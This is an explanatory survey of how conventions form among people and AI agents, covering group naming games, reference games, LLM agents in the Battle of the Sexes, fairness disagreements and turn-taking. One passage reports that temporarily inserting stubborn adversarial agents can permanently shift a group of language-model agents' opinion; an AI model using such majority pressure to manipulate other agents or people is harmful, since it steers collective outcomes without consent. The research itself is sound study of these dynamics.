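When all four hearers must know a word for the group to agree on it, agreements are rarer than in pairs, but each one covers five agents instead of two. If each hearer knows the word with probability 0.6, an encounter brings an average of 0.65 agents into an agreement, compared with 1.2 in a pair. At 0.9, the averages are 3.3 and 1.8. Requiring unanimity therefore slows the spread of a word that few agents know and speeds up the spread of one that is already common, with the break-even point at a probability of about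 0.74.

The rule also determines how much advantage a local majority has. Suppose that in a group of three, two agents know only A and one knows only B. Under unanimity, this group cannot agree on a word in a single encounter. With probability 2/3, an A agent speaks and the B agent adds A to its list. With probability 1/3, the B agent speaks and both A agents add B. On average, the number of agents who know only A and the number who know only B each fall by 2/3, so the majority has no advantage. Under the union rule, when an A agent speaks, the other A agent already knows the word, so the B agent has to give up B. The number who know only A then stays the same on average, while the number who know only B still falls by 2/3. Iacopini and colleagues derive their equations for groups of three by adding up such cases over every possible combination of members.

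*Naming Game on Networks* (Gao, Chen and Chan, 2013) describes an earlier version in which every member of a group both speaks and hears, and the group can discuss several words at once. Larger groups made the whole population agree faster. The effect of group size is less simple when there is a single speaker and a strict rule.

In the classic pairwise game, about 10% of committed agents can overturn a convention. Iacopini and colleagues found that one can be enough when agents interact in groups. They used records of face-to-face contact among 327 people at a French high school, in groups of two to five. Everyone started with the same word except one committed agent, chosen at random. That agent converted the whole school in a run representative of 95% of their simulations.

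The lone committed agent's success also depended on the model's acceptance probability, the chance that a group which could agree does so and deletes its other words. In this example it was 0.336. When the researchers raised it to 1, as in the classic game, the committed agent failed. If acceptance is certain, an agent that has picked up the new word soon meets users of the old one and deletes the new word again. A lower probability lets agents keep both words for longer and pass the new one on. This helps the committed agent most because it never deletes its own word.

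When the acceptance probability is very low, both words stay in use indefinitely, so a committed minority of 3% took over completely only within an intermediate range of probabilities. Under the unanimity rule, this range narrowed as the interaction size rose from 2 to 5, then widened in much larger groups, such as groups of 40. A larger group is less likely to contain only agents who know the minority's word, but each agreement converts more agents. The first effect is stronger in groups of moderate size and the second in large ones.

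Under the union rule, the minority needs only one ally in the group, and a bigger group is more likely to contain one. In groups of three, 8% of committed agents were enough to overturn the convention even when acceptance was certain. Exposing deviants to more people therefore protects a convention only under some rules and at some group sizes. According to *Hyper-cores promote localization and efficient seeding in higher-order processes* (2023), committed agents also benefit from starting in hyper-cores, which are sets of agents connected by many large groups.

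These simulations follow fixed rules, and the researchers set the acceptance probability. Iacopini and colleagues suggest testing the model on groups of people that include artificial agents, which would block agreement at a controlled rate. For language-model agents, researchers would have to measure acceptance, which probably depends on the prompt and on how many others use the word.

### How groups of people agree on names

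Psychologists have studied real groups with reference games. One player describes an abstract figure, and the others pick it out from a set. Early descriptions are long, such as "the upside-down martini glass in a wire stand". After a few repetitions, the same players may just say "martini".

*Two's company but six is a crowd* (Boyce, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) reports 98 of these games, played online by 390 people in groups of two to six. Each group went through the same 12 figures six times, with a new speaker each time. Listeners learned only whether they had chosen correctly, so they could not simply memorise which words belonged to which figure. Listeners earned points for each correct choice and the speaker earned the listeners' average, so everyone had a reason to cooperate.

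Larger groups understood each other about as well as smaller ones but needed more words. Each additional player added about 1.7 words to the speaker's description of a figure. Larger groups also took longer to settle on names. In pairs, most of the words used in the final round had appeared by the second round, while groups of five or six were still introducing new words in the final round. One group of four never found a short name for one figure and described its geometry every time.

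Speaking experience seems to explain only a small part of the effect of group size. Each person speaks three times in a pair but only once in a group of six, and people who had spoken before used fewer words. When Boyce and colleagues took this into account, the effect of group size remained almost as large. A more likely explanation is that people see different things in the same figure, so a speaker with five listeners has to find a description that works for all of them.

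How group members can communicate matters as well as how many there are. Boyce, Hawkins and colleagues (2024), in *Interaction structure constrains the emergence of conventions in group communication*, ran 313 games with 1,319 people and varied how freely group members could respond to the speaker and to each other. Large groups with restricted communication struggled most to form conventions of their own, while members converged more strongly in smaller groups and in groups that could talk freely. Language-model agents that receive only a score after each group encounter are somewhat like the restricted groups, so if they fail to agree, limited communication might be more of a cause than the number of agents.

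A name agreed with one partner does not automatically carry over to the next. In a 1992 experiment, Deanna Wilkes-Gibbs and Herbert Clark replaced the listener after six rounds. Speakers dropped the short names they had established, went back to long descriptions, and shortened them again with the new partner. In *From partners to populations*, Hawkins, Franke and colleagues (2021) explain this as a reasonable response to limited evidence. A partner may understand a name such as "martini" because everybody would, or because the pair has spent ten minutes agreeing on it.

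An agent could handle this problem in three ways, which Hawkins, Goodman and colleagues (2020), in *Generalizing meanings from partners to populations*, compare. It could pool everything it has learned and treat all partners alike. It could keep a separate record for each partner and start afresh with every stranger. Or it could do some of both, with beliefs about each partner's usage and about the community from which partners come. In their notation,

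P(φₖ, Θ | Dₖ) ∝ P(Dₖ | φₖ) P(φₖ | Θ) P(Θ),

where Dₖ is the agent's experience with partner *k*, φₖ is how that partner uses words, and Θ is what is typical of the community. The middle factor links the two levels. A partner probably talks like the rest of the community, but may differ.

A simplified calculation with the variances from their simulations shows how quickly this kind of agent generalises. Suppose the agent starts with no expectation about a word, then learns exactly how its partners use the word, and they all use it with the same strength. After *n* partners, the agent should expect a stranger to use the word with *n*/(*n* + 1) of that strength: half after one partner, two-thirds after two and three-quarters after three. It therefore has more reason to be cautious with its second partner than with its fourth.

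To test this, the researchers put 92 people into 23 communities of four. Everyone played 16 trials with each of the other three members in turn. People adapted to each partner but also carried more over from one partner to the next, and the communities converged. The agents in the naming game cannot show this pattern because the prompt presents all their partners as the same Player 2, which completely pools their experience across partners.

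Recent language models may not form partner-specific naming pacts even when they could. *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (2026) uses a game in which one player guides another to one of 20 pieces on a board, and the two swap roles after each success. Unlike people, agents that can process both images and text succeeded at the task without developing names specific to their partner. A name could therefore spread more easily through a population of such agents, but they would also adapt less to a partner who understands words differently.

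Boyce, Prystawski and colleagues, in *Idiosyncratic but not opaque*, found that outsiders, both people and models that process images and text, could often interpret the names that pairs developed in reference games. So the return to longer descriptions may owe as much to the speaker's caution as to any obscurity in the names. Changing partners can even improve a convention. In a maze experiment described in *Instituting interaction*, people who kept switching partners within a community were more likely than fixed pairs to adopt an abstract coordinate system, which worked for mazes of any shape. They still talked in pairs, so the advantage came from the network and not from a larger interaction size.

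Listeners in a group have different histories, so a speaker cannot adapt fully to any one of them. Boyce and colleagues describe two strategies from earlier research. Speakers may aim at the least informed listener or somewhere in the middle. With three experienced listeners and one newcomer, for example, speakers used shorter descriptions than when newcomers made up more of the audience.

### When every agent sees the whole group

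Language-model agents can also receive far more information than a person in a conversation. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026), each agent supports one of two opinions. At every step, one randomly chosen agent sees all the others' current opinions and then states which opinion it supports. The agents have no memory of earlier steps, and the prompt offers no reward for agreeing.

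The state of the group is *m*, the number of agents supporting the first opinion minus the number supporting the second, divided by the total. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means an even split. Across nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, one formula gave a good account of the probability that an agent picks the first opinion in almost all cases:

*P*(*m*) = ½ {tanh[β(*m* + *h*)] + 1}.

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1. The majority force β measures how strongly an agent responds to the group, and at β = 0 the agent chooses at random. The bias *h* is positive if the model leans towards the first opinion and negative if it leans towards the second.

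An agent with β = 2 and a slight preference for the first opinion (*h* = 0.1) picks that opinion about 60% of the time in an evenly split group. If three-quarters of the group supports the second opinion, *m* is −0.5, and the majority outweighs this preference, so the agent picks the first opinion only 17% of the time.

A whole group can get stuck in this way. In a large group, the average opinion stops changing when *m* = tanh[β(*m* + *h*)]. For the values above, one solution has nearly everyone supporting the first opinion, but another has about 97% supporting the second, against every agent's bias. This second state can persist only if the bias is weak enough for the given majority force. At β = 2, *h* must be below about 0.27. With a stronger bias, the group returns to the opinion its agents favor, and if β is 1 or less, it returns however weak the bias is.

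De Marzo and colleagues found that the starting split affected where groups of Gemma 3 27B agents ended up for some pairs of opinions but not for others. Groups of 50 that started evenly divided between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification" moved to the first. When about 90% of the agents started with the second, almost all groups stayed there. With "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels", groups moved to renewable energy from any starting point. For more than 60% of the opinion pairs tested on this model, a group can get stuck on the opinion most of its agents started with. The share was 60% for Gemini and 30% for ChatGPT.

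A temporary push can have a lasting effect for the same reason. In one demonstration, the researchers added 35 agents that always supported biological sex classification to a group of 50, then removed them, and the group did not revert. For renewable energy, even 225 stubborn agents had no lasting effect. The paper's abstract mentions "small numbers" of adversarial agents, but 35 of 85 is over 40%, so this example illustrates that claim only weakly. The formula predicts the tipping points fairly well across models and opinions.

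These results are only partly about convention, because no agent needs the others to share its opinion and the game therefore has no coordination problem. But agents that conform to a majority without any reward would also do so in a coordination game, and they would see the majority more clearly than agents meeting in pairs. Suppose 60% of a large population uses one name and the rest use another. An agent that remembers five random partners will see a majority for the less common name about 32% of the time, while an agent that sees everyone will not make this mistake.

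The design also makes interaction size equal to population size, since every agent responds to all the others, so adding agents changes both. This could matter a great deal. Flint and colleagues mention earlier research in which populations of fully informed agents failed to reach an ordered state above a certain size, whereas their own pairwise populations became more predictable as they grew. To separate the two effects, an experiment could keep 1,000 agents and vary how many opinions each sees.

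### Audiences, coalitions and third parties

In a pair, the speaker's only listener is the partner whose response decides whether the encounter succeeds. In a larger group, others may overhear. *When three's a crowd* tests the effect of overhearing on how groups of three develop shared codes. In some groups, the third person could hear the other two talk, and in others each conversation was private. The paper reports that groups with open conversations were more likely to end up with one code for all three people and more likely to reduce it to a single word, a difference that came from who could hear, since all groups were the same size.

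Coalitions need at least three agents, because two allies need someone to outnumber. Having more than two agents also changes which outcomes are stable. In the ordinary two-player game, a mismatch is never an equilibrium, since either player would gain by switching to the other's name. But if four agents earn points only when all four choose the same name, a two-against-two split is an equilibrium. One agent switching alone makes it three against one, which still earns nothing. To escape the split, two agents who chose the same name have to switch together, or one has to switch first without any immediate gain and the other has to follow.

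If a matching majority is enough for a reward, the reward will be given in every round when three agents choose between two names, because at least two of them always match. The experimenter has to decide whether an agent that chose the other name shares the reward. If it does not, two agents can settle on a name, and the third must adopt it or lose points every round.

A convention can also affect third parties who take no part in the encounters that create it. For example, two large firms may agree on an invoice format that requires a small supplier to buy new software. Even an accurate payoff table for the two firms leaves out the supplier's costs.

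## Agents that prefer different conventions

Suppose the two friends from the dinner example still want to eat together, but A now prefers Luigi's and B prefers Fabio's. Game theorists have long called this game the Battle of the Sexes, and many now call it Bach or Stravinsky. A common version has these payoffs, with A's first in each cell.

| | B goes to Luigi's | B goes to Fabio's |
| --- | --- | --- |
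| **A goes to Luigi's** | 10, 7 | 0, 0 |
| **A goes to Fabio's** | 0, 0 | 7, 10 |

This is still a coordination problem by Lewis's standard, because the friends' common interest predominates. Their payoffs in any one outcome differ by at most 3, while meeting is worth at least 7 to each. There are still two equilibria in which they meet, but each friend now has a reason to hold out for the one they prefer.

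### What holding out costs

A should go to Luigi's whenever the chance of finding B there is above 7/17, about 41%. Likewise, B should go to Fabio's whenever the chance of finding A there is above 7/17. If neither knows what the other will do, A may go to Luigi's while B goes to Fabio's, and both get nothing.

The game also has a mixed equilibrium, in which each friend chooses at random. If A goes to Luigi's with probability *p*, B can expect 7*p* there and 10(1 − *p*) at Fabio's. These are equal when *p* = 10/17, so A and, by the same calculation, B each pick their favourite about 59% of the time. Each friend then expects 7 × 10/17, or about 4.1, which is less than the 7 that either would get by giving way to a friend who insists. They miss each other on 52% of evenings, because both insist (35%) or both give way (17%).

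The friends meet even less often when their preferences are stronger. If the favourite is worth 20 instead of 10, each friend insists on it 74% of the time, and they meet on only 38% of evenings.

The friends do better if one of them always gives way, if they take turns, or if a signal they can both see decides for them. The results over ten evenings compare as follows.

| How they choose | A's total | B's total | What it requires |
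| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At random, as in the mixed equilibrium | about 41 | about 41 | Nothing shared |
| B always gives way | 100 | 70 | Both expect B to give way |
| They take turns | 85 | 85 | Repeated meetings, and agreement on whose turn it is |
| They follow a coin toss | 85 on average | 85 on average | A signal that both see and read the same way |

The simplest solution is for one friend to give way. If B does, the arrangement is stable, because B would only lose by going to Fabio's alone. But each friend would rather the other gave way. Taking turns removes most of the inequality, though the friends still have to settle whose favourite comes first. A coin toss works even if they meet only once. If the coin picks Luigi's and A follows it, B gets 7 by following it too and nothing by ignoring it. Game theorists call such an arrangement a correlated equilibrium.

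When members of a population meet at random, two strangers have no shared history from which to work out whose turn it is. They could still take turns by using a public signal such as the date, for example by choosing Luigi's on even days and Fabio's on odd ones.

### A population with several tastes

Köster, McKee and colleagues (2020), in *Model-free conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning with heterogeneous preferences*, studied this conflict in a whole population. They used reinforcement-learning agents, which learn by trial and error which actions earn more reward. 24 agents moved around a field of 685 berry plants in five colours. A ripe berry of an agent's favourite colour earned it 2 points, and any other ripe berry earned 1. Agents could also recolour unripe berries. Berries ripened much faster when many others had the same colour, so the agents could all eat the most berries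 if the whole field was one colour, no matter which. Each agent also had a beam that removed another agent from the game for 200 steps of an 8,000-step episode.

With two colours and two groups, this game has the same strategic structure as the Battle of the Sexes. But agents here have to discover the rules and carry out a choice through many small actions, and planting takes time away from eating.

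A field with a single colour is an equilibrium as long as one agent can change only a small part of it. Suppose the ripening rate rises with the cube of a colour's share of the field. An agent that recolours a tenth of a red field to its favourite blue lowers the ripening rate of red berries from 1 to 0.73 and raises that of blue berries from 0 to only 0.001. The condition that Köster and colleagues derive implies that the agent would gain from this only if a blue berry were worth about 270 times as much as a red one.

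When the field started out entirely yellow, four groups of agents with different favourite colours learned to leave it that way and stopped removing each other. Even a population in which every agent preferred red made no strong attempt to replace the yellow. So a population can keep a convention even when all its members prefer another one.

Starting from an even mix of colours was much harder. Four groups of six agents kept replanting over each other's work and ate little. In separate experiments, Köster and colleagues found several things that could decide which colour won:

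- **Group size.** Populations ate well only when a large share of the agents had the same favourite, and not always then. In a large group, an agent's planting is less likely to be wasted.
- **Brightness.** With four equal groups, the colour that the researchers had made brighter took over. Agents see the field through a neural network that responds more to bright objects, so this is a crude version of Schelling's salience.
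- **Strength of preference.** A group of 8 could move the field towards its colour against a group of 16, but only if its favourite berry was worth very much more to it than the other.

The researchers had also expected a few very keen members to help their group by acting first. But in a comparison of six runs, groups whose members all earned 3 points for their favourite generally did better than groups in which this reward ranged from 2 to 5 and averaged 3.

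In a longer experiment, the groups had 11, 5, 4 and 4 members, and the largest group preferred red. At first each group planted its own colour. Later the blue group began to plant red, and then the yellow group did too, although red berries were worth only half as much to both groups as their favourite colours. Once red ripened faster, planting it brought them more reward than planting a competing colour.

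Köster and colleagues define how strongly a population follows a convention by how far the colours' actual shares are from those expected if every agent planted its favourite with equal success. The expected shares match the sizes of the groups, here about 46%, 21%, 17% and 17%. Under this definition, a population that only satisfies its members' existing tastes, such as the Llama 3 agents that agree on "A" in the naming game, would not count as following a convention.

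No population that started from mixed colours reached a field of one colour. Even when all 24 agents had the same favourite colour, they stopped planting once that colour covered about 58% of the field, because after that each agent did better by eating and leaving the planting to others. This free-rider problem would exist even without any conflict over colours.

The beam made agreement harder. When the researchers disabled it, populations settled more thoroughly on one colour. Agents could in theory have used the beam to punish those who planted the wrong colour, but they could equally have used it to drive rivals away from nearby berries.

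The agents also followed their conventions out of habit and could not change them quickly. In one test, the program drew 24 players at random from 12 trained networks at the start of each episode, so the largest group could differ between episodes. The agents did not learn to switch to the colour with the most support in each episode.

### Disagreement about what is fair

Köster and colleagues trained their agents together, so the groups could adapt to each other over many episodes. But two companies may train their negotiating agents separately, so that the agents meet only after training. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, studied what can go wrong in this situation, even if both companies want their agents to be fair.

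In the standard Battle of the Sexes, the two players' positions are symmetric, so any impartial principle of fairness leads to a fair coin toss. Stastny and colleagues therefore changed the payoffs to remove the symmetry.

| | Player 2 chooses B | Player 2 chooses S |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Player 1 chooses B** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1 chooses S** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Three reasonable principles now give three different answers. The utilitarian principle is to maximise the total payoff, which is 5 for B and 4 for S, so B is best. The egalitarian principle is to maximise the lower of the two payoffs, which is 1 for B and 2 for S, so S is best. The mathematician John Nash proposed maximising the product of the payoffs. The product is 4 for both B and S, but a fair coin toss between them gives average payoffs of 3 and 1.5, whose product is 4.5, so the coin toss is best.

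Stastny and colleagues call a conflict between such principles normative disagreement. If one agent follows the utilitarian principle and the other the egalitarian one, they choose different options and both get nothing. This can happen even when each agent chooses the option that is worse for itself. For example, an egalitarian player 1 chooses S, giving up a possible 4, while a utilitarian player 2 chooses B, accepting 1 for the sake of a higher total.

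Impartial principles rule out some outcomes. For example, none would favor payoffs of (1, 11) over (15, 10), because (1, 11) has a lower total, a lower minimum and more inequality. The difficulty is in choosing among the outcomes that remain.

The experiments compared games in which cooperation has one obvious form with games in which it has several. The first kind included the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where both players do better if both cooperate but each is tempted to exploit the other. The second kind included a repeated version of the game above and a grid game in which two agents collect coins. In the grid game, the agents get the highest total reward by collecting certain coins together, but this benefits one agent more. A fairer arrangement sometimes lets the other agent take a coin alone.

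They trained agents with two methods designed to produce cooperation, then tested each agent with its training partner and with agents from other training runs. In the games with one obvious form of cooperation, agents from different runs typically cooperated. In the other games, agents from different runs did somewhat worse than training partners when both followed the same principle and much worse when their principles differed. On a scale where 1 is the best possible result under one of the principles, two utilitarian agents from different runs scored 0.82 in the grid game. A utilitarian agent paired with one that tried to avoid inequality scored 0.12.

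One of the training methods did not specify a principle. Its agents still settled on different outcomes in different runs of the repeated game, so each pair had in effect formed its own convention, and agents from different runs failed to coordinate with each other. In the grid game, agents of the other type also sometimes mistook a partner's attempt at a fairer division for cheating and punished it.

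Stastny and colleagues propose agents that can follow more than one principle. Such an agent starts with one principle from a list. If its partner seems to be following another principle on the list, the agent picks again at random. It punishes only behaviour that no listed principle explains. In the repeated game, two agents failed to coordinate only when their lists had no principle in common. In the grid game, pairing the utilitarian agent with a flexible one raised the score from 0.12 to 0.69.

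However, rigid partners can exploit flexible agents. An agent that accepts both principles ends up following whichever one its partner insists on. In the game above, a flexible player 1 gets 2 instead of 4 if its partner accepts only the egalitarian outcome. An agent can therefore do better by refusing to adapt. In *Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics*, a 2026 study, learning agents gave way to agents that stuck to their choice in the Battle of the Sexes.

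The remedy also assumes that each agent knows the other's payoffs and that programmers can list the relevant principles in advance. Stastny and colleagues suggest training agents to discuss which principle to use. Language-model agents can hold such a discussion, but talking has not reliably helped them in the games tested so far.

### Language models in the Battle of the Sexes

In early tests, models that preferred different options coordinated poorly. *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023) reports that GPT-4 mostly repeated its preferred option and only occasionally chose the one GPT-3.5 preferred, while GPT-3.5 also tended to repeat its own. GPT-4 did badly against a partner that alternated between the options. Different prompts did not solve the problem, and neither did different payoffs, which only led GPT-4 to repeat its new preferred option.

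People who play the game repeatedly typically take turns, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). Coordination improved significantly when researchers made GPT-4 predict the other player's move before choosing its own move. This fits the game's payoffs, because an agent that expects its partner to insist gets 7 by giving way and nothing by also insisting. The improvement suggests that GPT-4 could recognise the pattern but did not use it unless told to.

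Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025), in *FAIRGAME*, used the payoffs of 10, 7 and 0 in games of ten rounds. They tested four models in February 2025, in five languages, and told each agent to be either cooperative or selfish. All four models coordinated better as the game went on. By the last round, Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched almost every time and a GPT-4 model matched moderately often, but Mistral Large still had moderate trouble coordinating and Llama 3.1 remained largely uncoordinated.

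Claude matched more often than the others from the first round, before either agent could learn anything about its partner. Two copies of one model may start with the same habit, such as choosing the first option listed. If so, Claude might match less often when paired with another developer's model.

Coordination dropped sharply when agents were told to be selfish. A player that cares only about its own points should still give way if its partner won't, because 7 points are better than 0. These agents therefore seem to have taken "selfish" to mean stubborn. The averages for each model combine all the personality settings, so agents without personality instructions might have done better than these averages.

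Letting agents exchange messages did not consistently help either. *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (2025) reports that messages improved coordination in the prisoner's dilemma but tended to reduce it in the Battle of the Sexes. With Llama 4 Maverick, coordination in the Battle of the Sexes improved modestly over the course of the game without messages and declined slightly with them. The researchers ran fewer Battle of the Sexes games to save on computing costs, so the evidence is limited. Messages may not have helped in this game because an announcement such as "I will choose A" is useful only if the other player accepts it. If the players announce different favourites, they still have to decide who should give way.

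The largest of these studies is Affonso (2026), *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, which tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. The games included the Battle of the Sexes with the same payoffs and a second version with the favourites swapped. Across all six games in the coordination category, the models' choices matched between 62% and 85% of the time. That range is fairly narrow, especially compared with cooperation rates, which varied from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6.

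The pooled figure is of little use for studying conflicts of interest, though, because besides the Battle of the Sexes, the category includes games in which both players prefer the same outcome. It also includes matching pennies, where one player wins by matching and the other by not matching. Two skilled players should match only half the time in that game, so if all six games count equally, a pair that plays every one perfectly would score only about 92%.

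The nine frontier models in the study never played each other; only the other 16 models, mostly cheaper ones, did. In the Battle of the Sexes, the frontier models played one trial against each fixed opponent, which always chose one option, always chose the other, or alternated. This can show whether a model detects a pattern and adapts to it, but not which of two capable models accepts the other's preferred option when both can adapt.

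Affonso reports results for a bargaining game in which two players each demand a share of 100 tokens. Both get what they asked for if the demands add up to no more than 100, and otherwise both get nothing. Any division of the whole sum is an equilibrium, so the game is like a Battle of the Sexes with many options. Anthropic's models asked for 32% to 41% on average, while OpenAI's newest models demanded more. Two agents that each ask for 32% to 41% avoid a breakdown but leave 18 to 36 tokens unclaimed, so they lose out by both giving way, as players can in the Battle of the Sexes.

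A model's cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma did not predict how much it demanded here, so developers cannot assume that a cooperative model will also be good at settling conflicts over a convention. Anthropic's models mentioned fairness in their reasoning two to three times as often as other developers' models did. If developers train different ideas of fairness into their models, agents from different companies could have the normative disagreement that Stastny and colleagues describe, but Affonso did not test this.

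### Whether agents learn to take turns

In *The Coordination Gap*, Papadopoulos, Freire and colleagues (2026) studied turn-taking among 2 to 10 agents. They built on a two-player game called Battle of the Exes, in which the players get nothing if they choose the same option. If they choose differently, one gets 3 points and the other 2. As in the Battle of the Sexes, both players need an arrangement but disagree about who should get the better part. In a 2016 experiment by Hawkins and Goldstone, pairs of people took turns much more often when they could see each other move, and some came close to alternating perfectly.

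In the version for larger groups, agents race to a jar of honey, choosing at each step whether to move or wait. An agent that arrives alone gets 100 points. If several but not all arrive together, each gets a small share, and if all arrive together, they get nothing. The best fair solution is for the agents to take turns. Papadopoulos and colleagues define perfect alternation among *n* agents as each agent winning exactly once in every *n* consecutive rounds.

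Common measures of efficiency and fairness can both be perfect even when the agents don't all take turns. Researchers often report efficiency as the points collected divided by the maximum, and fairness as the fewest wins of any agent divided by the most. They usually calculate fairness only over agents that have won at least once, since a single agent with no wins would otherwise make it zero. If two of ten agents alternate wins and the other eight never win, efficiency is 1, and fairness is also 1 because the eight are excluded. Both scores are also 1 if one of two agents wins the first 500 rounds and the other wins the next 500.

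To detect such patterns, Papadopoulos and colleagues look at every run of *n* consecutive rounds. Their main measure gives each run the score

(*f*/*τ*)² × *h*/[*n*(*n* − 1)],

where *f* is the number of different agents that reached the jar, *τ* is the total number of arrivals, and *h* is the number of times an agent did not reach it. The final score is the average over all runs.

If three agents, A, B and C, win in that order, then *f* = 3, *τ* = 3 and *h* = 6, which gives a score of 1. If B wins first, C wins second, and A and B then arrive together, *f* is still 3, but *τ* is 4 and *h* is 5, so the score is 0.47. If A wins three times in a row, the score is 0.11. For the two agents that each won 500 consecutive rounds, the average score is about 0.25, compared with 1 for perfect alternation.

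The agents used Q-learning, a simple method in which each agent keeps a table of the reward it expects from each action in each situation. The researchers compared them with agents that moved or waited at random. In the results below, the trained agents could see who had won the previous round.

| Number of agents | Random agents | Trained agents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 0.36 | 0.14 |
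| 5 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| 8 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.05 |

Training made turn-taking worse than chance at every group size. The usual measures barely reflected this. For example, five agents scored 0.96 on a fairness measure based on points. Random play also scored high on these measures, with two random agents reaching an efficiency of 0.82 and a fairness of 0.97.

Random agents spread their wins across the group, while trained agents developed fixed habits that concentrated access to the jar or led to collisions. The trained agents' scores rose during early training, when they still tried many actions at random, and fell as this exploration faded. An agent that waits is rewarded only several rounds later, when its turn comes, and then only if the others have also learned to wait. A lack of information does not explain the failure to take turns, because a rule such as "after agent 3 wins,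 agent 4 goes next" requires knowing only the previous winner.

These learners were very simple. A version with a small neural network did no better among three agents, but Papadopoulos and colleagues say that more sophisticated methods might. A language-model agent could know about turn-taking from its training data and would not have to discover it by chance. However, it might not use this knowledge. GPT-4, for example, failed to alternate.

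### Competing for a limited resource

Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, tested language-model agents on a related problem. In each round, three or four agents independently decided whether to request a resource that only one or two of them could use. The agents knew the group size and the resource's capacity, and they saw the number of requests in recent rounds. They could not communicate and were not told who had made each request, so it was hard to work out whose turn it was.

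When four agents shared a resource with capacity for two, larger models such as GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 overloaded it in 72.5% of rounds, and smaller models such as GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku did so in 53.8%. If each agent had tossed a coin to decide whether to request the resource, at least three would have requested it, causing an overload, in 5/16 of rounds (31.25%).

The coin toss is a demanding comparison, however, because of how the agents earned points. An agent gained 1 point for requesting when there was room or for staying away during an overload, and it lost 1 otherwise. Even when one agent could end an overload by staying away, it would not gain by doing so. If one of three requesting agents stayed away instead, the overload would end, but that agent would still lose a point because staying away would now be the wrong choice. In the mixed equilibrium of this game, each agent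 requests about 65% of the time, and overloads occur in about 57% of rounds. The smaller models came close to that overload rate. The larger ones did worse than both the equilibrium and the coin toss, so the payoffs alone do not explain their result.

The evidence that greater ability caused the difference is weaker, because the runs also varied in the personalities that the prompts gave the agents and in how much randomness the researchers added. Mori and Johnson acknowledge that these variations may have affected the comparison. Personality had a large effect in a separate test, in which three agents shared a resource with room for only one. Cautious agents overloaded the resource in 25% of rounds, about as often as agents that each made requests at random a third of the time. Agents told to follow trends overloaded it in 81%, and optimists in 89%.

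Across 43 runs with 154 agents, Mori and Johnson sorted the agents into three types by their behaviour.

| Type | Share of agents | Rounds with a request | Longest wait for the resource, on average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opportunistic | 48% | 85% | 35 rounds |
| Aggressive | 27% | 59% | 11 rounds |
| Conservative | 25% | 20% | 74 rounds |

The names are somewhat misleading, since the "opportunistic" agents made the most requests. They rarely got the resource because so many others were requesting it too. Three of the conservative agents went 100 rounds without getting it. The groups partly overlap, and runs lasted between 30 and 100 rounds, so the waiting times are not fully comparable.

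Part of this division came from the prompts. Agents told to avoid risk became conservative 58% of the time, while about three-quarters of the optimists and trend-followers became opportunistic. A cautious agent that gives way to an eager one prevents some overloads, but it gets no share of the resource in return, unlike the friend who gives way in the Battle of the Sexes.

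## Conventions that assign unequal roles

In the Battle of the Sexes, the friends disagree about where to eat, but they succeed by doing the same thing. Other conventions require people to do different things, as when one dancer leads and the other follows, or one driver waits while another goes through a narrow gap. The philosopher Cailin O'Connor calls a game correlative if the players succeed by matching and complementary if they succeed by taking different roles. In *The Cultural Red King Effect*, O'Connor (2017) applies this distinction to bargaining between social groups.

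### The dropped telephone call

Lewis's example of the dropped call shows why a complementing convention needs roles. If both people ring back, they get a busy signal, and if both wait, nothing happens.

| | B rings back | B waits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A rings back** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **A waits** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

Suppose everyone in a town has this problem, and a share *p* of them always ring back while the rest always wait. Two random people then reconnect with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is at most one half. In a matching game, the town could coordinate every time if everyone adopted the same habit. Here, a shared habit can work only if people can tell their two positions apart.

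When a phone call drops, the two people can coordinate on who rings back because both know who made the call. If the original caller always rings back, the rule works every time. The opposite rule would work equally well, which is why the rule is a convention. Neither person cares much which part they play, so nobody needs power over the other to establish it. Lepore and Stone, in *David Lewis on Convention*, mention acquaintances who still follow the rule on mobile phones, although the person who received the call can now redial just as easily.

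Lewis thought the difference between matching and complementing was partly a matter of description. If one action is described as "ring back only if you made the call" and the other as "ring back only if you did not", the two people succeed by choosing the same action, and the payoff table is the same as the one for the two restaurants. But an agent can only carry out these actions if it knows its role. The language-model version of the naming game has no speaker or hearer, so its agents have no role on which to base a choice.

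### Owners and intruders

Roles matter more when one of them pays better. In the Hawk-Dove game, two players want a resource worth *V*. Each can fight for it (Hawk) or back down (Dove). Two Doves share it, a Hawk takes all of it from a Dove, and two Hawks fight at a joint cost *C*, which is greater than *V*. Amadae and Watts (2022), in *Red Queen and Red King Effects in cultural agent-based modeling*, use these payoffs:

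| | B plays Hawk | B plays Dove |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A plays Hawk** | (*V* − *C*)/2 each | *V*, 0 |
| **A plays Dove** | 0, *V* | *V*/2 each |

Let *V* be 10 and *C* be 20, so that each player loses 5 in a fight. If the players cannot tell their positions apart, in equilibrium each plays Hawk with probability *V*/*C*, which is one half here. A quarter of all encounters then end in a fight, and each player averages only 2.5.

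If both players can see which of them got to the resource first, they can avoid getting hurt by following a rule that owners fight and intruders back down. Biologists call this strategy Bourgeois. Neither player gains by changing alone, because an intruder that fought would get −5 instead of 0, and an owner that backed down would get 5 instead of 10. The payoffs would support the reverse rule equally well, with intruders fighting and owners backing down.

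A player that is the owner half the time averages 5 under this convention, twice the 2.5 it would get with no convention. But a player that is always the intruder gets 0. So a convention about who yields can leave some of its followers worse off than having none, even though they cannot do better by breaking it alone. In the Battle of the Sexes, by contrast, even the friend who always gives way does better than when both choose at random.

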